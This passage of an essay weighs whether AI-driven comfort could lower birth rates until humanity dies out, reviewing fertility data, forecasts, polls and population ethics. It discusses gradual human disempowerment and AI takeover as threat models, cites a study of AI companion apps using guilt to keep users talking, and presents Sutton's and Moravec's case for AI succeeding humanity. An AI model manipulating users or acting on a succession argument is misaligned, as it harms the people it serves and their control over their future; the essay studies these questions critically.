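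The Haredim also provide some evidence that people without jobs can keep having children. Only about half of Haredi men work. Many of the others study religious texts full time, while their families live on the wives' earnings, donations and state benefits. Study gives these men a respected role, and the community expects them to marry and have many children. But many of these families are poor, so their example does not show what would happen to the Haredim if everyone lived in great comfort.

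### What AI could do to closed communities

Communities with large families often restrict their members' contact with outsiders and technology. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* describes a study of speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the language of most Amish. Those who lived on farms without phones showed no sign of limiting births, while the whole group showed modest signs of doing so from their late thirties. People who reject phones may be more traditional in other ways, so this does not prove that phones reduce births.

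AI could make it easier to leave the Amish. A young person who leaves today has usually finished school at about 14 and may lose close contact with family. An AI tutor could provide further education, and an AI companion could provide some company. A universal basic income would remove the fear of poverty. Machines could also undercut the furniture-making and building work that supports many Amish families, and richer buyers might outbid them for the farmland that each larger generation needs.

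The same technology could help communities stay closed. Many Haredim already use phones that block forbidden content, and an AI filter could do this more thoroughly. AI tutors that follow a community's rules could replace outside teachers, and transfers could support large families without requiring parents to work among outsiders. Amish retention has risen over the past century, even as the outside world became richer and offered more entertainment.

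To cause extinction, AI would have to keep drawing people away from high-fertility communities, generation after generation. If it drew away 99% of the Amish at once, about 4,200 would remain, somewhat fewer than there were in 1900. At their recent growth rate, they would return to their present number in about 150 years. But if AI caused only 40% of children to stay in every generation, even a community averaging five children per woman would shrink. For extinction, this would have to happen in every high-fertility community, including any that formed later.

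### Policy, longer lives and artificial wombs

A lasting return to replacement fertility would prevent extinction whenever it came, but a later return would leave a smaller population. Spears and colleagues find that the population would settle at about 8 billion if fertility began to recover in 2125. If the recovery began in 2175, the population could settle at 2 to 4 billion, depending on how low fertility had fallen. If fertility is 1.66 before the recovery, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7% smaller.

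No government has yet brought about such a recovery. Romania banned most abortions in 1966 and made modern contraception almost unobtainable. The total fertility rate nearly doubled within a year, to about 3.7, but soon fell again. According to *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), which reviews Geruso and Spears's later paper, the policy had no effect on completed fertility. China's government was more successful at lowering fertility. Its 1970s campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children reduced fertility by almost one child per woman. But fertility was already falling, and it is easier to speed up a decline than to reverse one.

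Longer lives would mostly delay extinction. Spears and colleagues find that raising life expectancy from 100 to 120 makes little difference to their projections, because most of the added years come after people have had their children. Even if ageing ended and only one person in 1,000 died each year, a population of 8.2 billion that had no more children would fall below one million in about 9,000 years. People who lived for a thousand years would still need about two children per woman to replace themselves, but they could have them centuries apart if medicine also kept them fertile.

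Artificial wombs would spare women the risks of pregnancy and could allow parenthood at any age. They would not make people want to raise children, so births might rise only among people whom pregnancy or infertility had stopped. They could prevent extinction if institutions used them to produce children and then raised those children without parents. A stable population of 10 million people who live to 80 needs 125,000 births a year. If women averaged 1.4 children, institutions would have to supply about 42,000 of those births each year and raise the children, which a rich automated economy could easily afford.

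Romania's state homes show how raising children in institutions can harm them. By 1989 the homes held more than 100,000 children, partly because of the abortion ban. Researchers later chose at random which of 136 young children in institutions would move to foster families. At four and a half, those who moved scored about eight points higher on intelligence tests than those who stayed. Robots might give children much more attention than overworked staff did, but no one knows how children raised mainly by machines would develop. If these children also had few children of their own, the institutions would be needed indefinitely, and humanity's survival would depend on whoever controlled the machines continuing to run them.

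## How the scenarios are judged: forecasts, methods and ethics

Forecasters have estimated how far automation will go, whether governments will introduce a basic income, whether large democracies will survive and when the world's population will peak. None of these forecasts covers the comfort objection's full sequence, in which people live well on transfers, lose their power and then have too few children.

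### How far automation will go

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked four groups about the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

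In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Even if it happened, the median economist expected 55% of American adults to have or want a job in 2050, compared with about 62% in 2025. The economists expected workers to receive 45% of output instead of 55%, while the AI experts expected 40%.

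These shares are far above the near-zero labour share in the first step of the comfort objection. They don't contradict the models in which the share collapses, because those models assume that machines can do every essential task, and the rapid scenario leaves some tasks to people. Many of the economists also expected companies to adopt AI slowly.

The economists were uncertain about their forecasts. In the rapid scenario, their typical 80% range for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. Karger and colleagues calculated that the economists disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. AI has improved a great deal since the survey closed, so they might now think rapid progress is more likely, but they could still disagree about its effects.

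### Whether governments would share the gains

Survey respondents were also asked about a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult, funded by a 15% tax on goods and services. About 48% of the public thought the government should introduce it "with at most minor alterations", as did 39.5% of superforecasters, 37% of economists and 35% of AI experts. The question mentioned no AI scenario, so the answers are about a basic income in an economy like today's. Economists expected the basic income to lower labour force participation by two percentage points by 2030, which would not matter if human work were no longer needed.

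The median economist gave a basic income less than a 1% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. Some respondents thought it would become inevitable if AI progressed rapidly. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, are less confident. Their forecast for the question *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?* is 25%, based on 181 forecasters. This figure is weak evidence of whether support would last, because a basic income could arrive later, or begin on time and then lose its value as Iran's did.

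Opinion polls suggest that most Americans doubt they will share in the gains. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* that more people expect AI to speed up growth than don't, but far more disagree than agree that it will create jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) covers trust and the choice between jobs and cash, and The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* covers public ownership.

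| Poll | American adults | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz | Over 7,300, October 2026 | Whether AI will bring faster growth, and more jobs | Positive minus negative answers: +10 for growth, −30 for jobs |
| Blue Rose Research | 2,716, March 2026 | Whether they trust leaders who say AI's productivity will benefit everyone | 36% trust, 56% distrust |
| Blue Rose Research | 6,594, March 2026 | What the government should prioritise if AI takes jobs | 54% creating good jobs, 17% direct income support, 15% neither |
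| The Next Web | 1,690 | Whether AI companies should have to give half their stock to a public fund | 69% in favour |

Support for sharing the gains depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. A public fund that owns half of every AI company would redistribute far more than most basic income proposals, yet it is much more popular than direct income support. But respondents had to choose between cash and jobs in the question about income support, while the question about the fund included no cost to them.

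One poll, by Blue Rose, asked 12,000 Americans about a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work (Ramamurti, *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*). When asked who should own the machines, people most often said that every citizen should own an equal share. They preferred a job guarantee to a basic income. Few welcomed the chance to do whatever interested them instead of working, and even among young people and non-voters, fewer than 30% did.

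A guaranteed job might preserve the respect that work brings, and that respect seems to help men marry in some places. But the job would not give workers back much leverage. If a machine could do the work better, their employer would lose nothing when they went on strike.

### Whether people would keep their influence

The forecast most closely related to a loss of human influence is about dictatorship. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. The median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. If AI progress was rapid, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian,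 and a 5% chance that at least three would.

A country could keep its elections and its place on the index while its citizens gradually lost influence, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. The experts' estimate therefore leaves out much of this concern.

The same panel estimated the risk of a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. The median expert put the risk at 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A gradual decline in births would not count, since no one would die early.

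### Whether the population would shrink

Most demographers expect the world's population to peak in 30 to 60 years and then fall for the first time since the Black Death, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. These projections extend current birth trends and do not assume that machines have replaced human work.

Two other forecasts do include AI, but they stop too soon, at five years after AGI. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024), 39 forecasters estimated a population of 8.89 billion, about what the UN projects for 2035 without any special role for AI. On the same site, in will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), 142 forecasters put the chance of human extinction at 2%.

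A war or an AI takeover could kill everyone within five years, but low fertility would have little effect in that time. Even if all births stopped on the day AGI arrived, ordinary deaths would reduce the world's population by only about 4% over those five years. Testing the comfort objection would require a longer-term forecast, for example of the total fertility rate fifty years after most people begin living on transfers.

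Forecasters also doubt that more comfortable lives would make people much more satisfied. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rapid progress to raise American life expectancy to 95 by 2100. But forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, whether or not AI progressed rapidly. Some who expected no improvement thought the new wealth would not reach most people, or that AI would cause a "crisis in human purpose".

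### Resistance and backlash

People who have enough to live on but are unhappy with how they live might fight back. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that scenarios of gradual decline mostly ignore this possibility. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, job losses and other harms accumulate until society collapses. In both, each harm makes the others worse, and almost nothing counteracts them.

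Jedlička expects people to push back because they respond to what they think is coming. If enough depositors believe a sound bank will fail, they can ruin it by withdrawing their money. A prediction can also prevent what it describes if it alarms people enough to act. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, perhaps before the technology exists. Such a change might slow, redirect or stop AI development.

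He imagines that people whose income depends on AI companies would defend the new order, while people who had lost their jobs or independence would oppose it. AI companions might add to both sides, because some users would grow attached to them and others would resent being managed by a machine. The people losing work are often skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than workers displaced by earlier automation. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use.

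Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance works while people have leverage. The studios needed the writers, and viewers had few substitutes for their work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make security forces strong enough to deter a revolution. Jedlička notes this assumption but does not refute it, and he accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. A country that restricted AI might also lose ground to rivals that did not. *Gradual Disempowerment* is also partly a warning, and it would have succeeded as one if it provoked enough resistance to prevent the decline.

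The critique is therefore strongest for the next few years, when most people can still withhold their labor. It gives less reason for hope about births, because a movement that won back people's jobs would return them to the conditions in which fertility has already fallen below replacement across much of the world.

His point about differences between countries matters more for extinction. He expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. Extinction would require all of these paths to end with too few births.

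### Multiplying the steps

The comfort objection can seem more likely than it is, because each step sounds plausible to someone who has already accepted the one before. Suppose each of the first five steps has a 60% chance and none affects the others. The chance that all five happen is then 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The probabilities in this example are illustrative and don't come from a survey. The result depends heavily on them. It is about 3% if each step has a 50% chance, 17% at 70% and 59% at 90%.

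In reality, the steps affect one another. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes extremely capable and persuasive. If it does, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 30% chance. Taken alone, each step still has a 60% chance, but the chance of all five is now about 30%, because if one step happens, each of the others probably does too.

Other connections make the sequence less likely. When people lose their power (step 3), the controllers of the machines lose one of their main reasons to keep them comfortable (step 2). If people lose their power in 60% of cases and the controllers keep supporting them in a third of those, both steps happen in 20% of cases, compared with 36% if the steps were independent. If each of the other three steps has a 60% chance, the chance of all five falls to about 4%.

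| How the steps are related, if each has a 60% chance on its own | Chance of all five (illustration) |
|---|---|
| No connection | 8% |
| Very capable AI makes every step more likely | 30% |
| Losing power makes continued support less likely | 4% |
| All five happen together or not at all | 60% |

Splitting a prediction into steps can also make the outcome look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, which came to roughly 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown strengths that will help in the fourth, so the later chances should have been higher than 50%. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy".

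A single chain of steps also leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome. Births can fall below replacement and stay there without full automation and without anyone losing power. If low births and no reversal each had an independent 60% chance, both would happen 36% of the time. In more than three quarters of those cases, at least one of the first three steps would not have happened, so comfort under the care of machines would not explain the outcome.

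But 60% is probably much too high for step 5, because that step itself requires many things to happen. If ten communities with large families each had an 80% chance of eventually falling below replacement fertility for good, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all ten doing so would be only 11%. Here too, a common cause would raise the figure. For example, an AI companion that drew young people away from one strict community might well draw them away from the others.

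### Would a painless end be bad?

Philosophers disagree about whether it would be a tragedy, or even a loss, if people had a truly free choice, few wanted children, and the last human died peacefully in old age.

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. A stable population of one billion people who live to 80 has 12.5 million births a year. Over a million years, that makes 12.5 trillion people, about a hundred times as many as have been born so far. If their lives would be good, then on this view it would be worse than any disaster in history if they were never born, even if no one suffered.

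In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live on for a very long time.

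Parfit also showed that, on the total view, a world with more people can be better even if their lives are much worse. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of one trillion, while two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of two trillion. On the total view, the second world is better, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view might also seem to oblige people to have children they do not want. Its supporters can answer that a result may be good without anyone having a duty to produce it, and that the burden on unwilling parents counts too.

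Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A child who is never conceived does not miss out on anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people". If that is right, letting humanity end would wrong no one, provided that people chose it and it hurt no one.

One difficulty for this view is that nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony. If a possible child's suffering is a reason not to create it, it is hard to explain why its happiness would not be a reason to create it. David Benatar accepts this difference. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better for humanity to die out sooner. He admits that the last generations would suffer as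 they ran out of young people to grow food and care for the sick. Full automation strengthens his case, because machines that did this work would prevent much of that suffering.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) comes closest to the case in the comfort objection. She uses contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that no one could reasonably reject. She considers four possible objections to extinction: that it prevents many people from being born, ends civilisation and rational life, causes pain or early death, and causes psychological distress.

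She accepts only the last two as reasons extinction could be wrong. People who never exist cannot reject a rule, and civilisation is not a person with interests of its own. So if everyone willingly stopped having children and no one suffered, she would not consider extinction wrong. Someone who longed for grandchildren might suffer, but this could hardly justify a rule that made another person bear a child.

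Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong the people who made sacrifices for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. But it is hard to say how much the living owe them. People who died fighting for freedom have already benefited several generations, and some were fighting for their descendants' right to make such decisions for themselves.

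### Whether the living need a future

Samuel Scheffler thinks the end of humanity would be terrible for people already alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where everyone has become infertile. No one dies early in that world, yet Scheffler expects people would become depressed and lose interest in much of what they do.

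Some activities would obviously lose their point, such as starting work on a cancer treatment that might take fifty years. Scheffler thinks the loss would spread to art, scholarship and perhaps even everyday pleasures, because people see these as part of an ongoing human history. Yet most of us find our lives worthwhile even though we know we will die, so he concludes that in some ways the survival of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own.

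This is a conjecture about how people would feel, and Susan Wolf questions it in a reply published with Scheffler's lectures. She suggests that people might recover from the shock and find purpose in looking after one another. Scheffler also imagines a sudden infertility that nobody chose, whereas in the comfort objection people choose to have few children and the decline takes centuries. At 1.4 children per woman, more than fifty generations would pass before only a handful of people were left. Nearly everyone could live a full life with other people coming after them, and only the last few generations would face what Scheffler describes.

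If he is right, those last few would have a strong reason to have children again, and the decline might stop. But no couple could save humanity alone, and each might hope that others would have the children, as people often hope that someone else will solve a shared problem.

Most people don't share Parfit's judgement unless something draws their attention to the future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the greater difference was between the two catastrophes. The share rose to nearly half when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and to about three quarters when the researchers told people that humanity would otherwise have a long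 and extremely good future. People seem to focus on the victims first, and to think about lost generations when there are no deaths to consider.

### Whether the choice would be free

All these arguments about voluntary extinction assume that people want the small families they have, but many Americans apparently want larger ones. The Institute for Family Studies' *US hurtling toward population decline* (2026) says that Americans want about 2.4 children on average but have fewer than 1.6. The institute campaigns for marriage and family life, and people who name an ideal number may not have considered what they would give up for it. Still, if Americans had as many children as they say they want, the population would grow.

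Other evidence suggests that people's wishes are changing. Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026), in *Falling Fertility*, examined why people intend to have fewer children than a decade earlier. The most important reason was that fewer people now believe men or women need children to lead a fulfilled life. Conflict between work and family contributed little. The change in belief looks more like freedom than manipulation, since people who would once have had children because everyone expected it can now choose not to.

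What people want can also adapt to what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A person who has failed for years to find a partner may similarly decide that family life was never appealing. The preference is sincere, but it does not prove that the person lost nothing.

Companies can design products to shape people's preferences. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the app used emotional pressure, such as guilt or neediness, which kept people talking for longer. A company that profits from each extra hour could discourage parenthood without opposing it, by making evenings with the companion slightly more attractive than going out to meet someone.

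Without leverage, people would also find it hard to change the product or the company's aims. The people who control the machines might even gain from fewer births. If they had to pay each person $15,000 a year, they would save $1.2 million for each person not born, assuming an 80-year life. This would give them a conflict of interest, but if thousands of owners shared the cost, each would save very little by discouraging births.

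John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting them choose. Giving up power in exchange for comfort raises a similar problem. The generation that made the exchange might be content with it, but its grandchildren would be born without that power and would never have agreed to give it up.

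Agreeing to have no children is also different from agreeing to the end of humanity. Everyone might want humanity to continue while each couple still preferred to have one child. The population would then shrink without anyone having chosen that, even though every family had the number of children it wanted. A society could vote on whether to reverse the decline, but the vote would not settle which families should be larger.

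Governments that override people's choices about children have a terrible record, whether they want more births or fewer. Romania's ban on abortion led to around 10,000 deaths from unsafe abortions. During a state of emergency in 1976, India's government sterilised more than six million men, and officials threatened many of them with the loss of wages, housing or food rations. American states sterilised over 60,000 people in the twentieth century under laws that aimed to stop those they considered unfit from having children.

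Doubts about whether a choice is free do not by themselves justify overriding it. A government could instead regulate AI companions, for example by forbidding them from pressuring users to stay, or by requiring companies to let users set limits that the company cannot quietly remove. It could also help people who want children but lack housing, money or fertility treatment. People would still be free to remain childless, and if births stayed low after these measures, that would be better evidence of a free choice than low births are now.

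### Whether AI successors would make up for the loss

Some people think that what matters could outlast biological humanity. Moravec called intelligent robots our "mind children" and expected them to carry on our civilisation as ordinary children do. *A gentle apocalypse* takes the same view. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that AI will inevitably succeed humanity, and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

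The total view can support replacing people with digital minds, because it counts wellbeing no matter who has it. If digital minds were conscious and happy, and the same resources supported ten of them for each human, replacing people would increase the total. No one knows whether such minds would feel anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned of a society full of technological wonders with no one conscious to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children.

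On the total view, replacing humans with digital minds may be better even if it is uncertain whether those minds are conscious. If there were a 20% chance that the ten digital minds were conscious and as happy as a person, their expected wellbeing would be twice that of the one human they replaced. Many people would consider that a reckless gamble because it carries an 80% chance of losing everything of value. Digital minds could also be conscious and miserable, in which case creating more of them would make things worse.

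Others reject succession even if the machines would be happy. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity against the charge that it resembles racism. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought a person might reasonably ask which side someone was on before considering the aliens' arguments. G. A. Cohen argued more generally that people have reason to keep existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something slightly better, much as parents would not exchange their child for a happier one.

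People can feel this kind of loyalty to humanity and still welcome AI successors, unless humans and digital minds come to compete for the same land and energy. A rich automated economy could support both, and a human population of ten million would use a tiny part of its resources.

Those who would accept the replacement of humans by AI also have to explain who has the right to decide on it. A few companies and governments now make most of the decisions about how AI develops. In a January 2026 survey of 8,559 Americans, Blue Rose Research found that 69% thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people, while 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial. The question was about harm, not replacement, but the answers don't suggest that most people would agree to be replaced.
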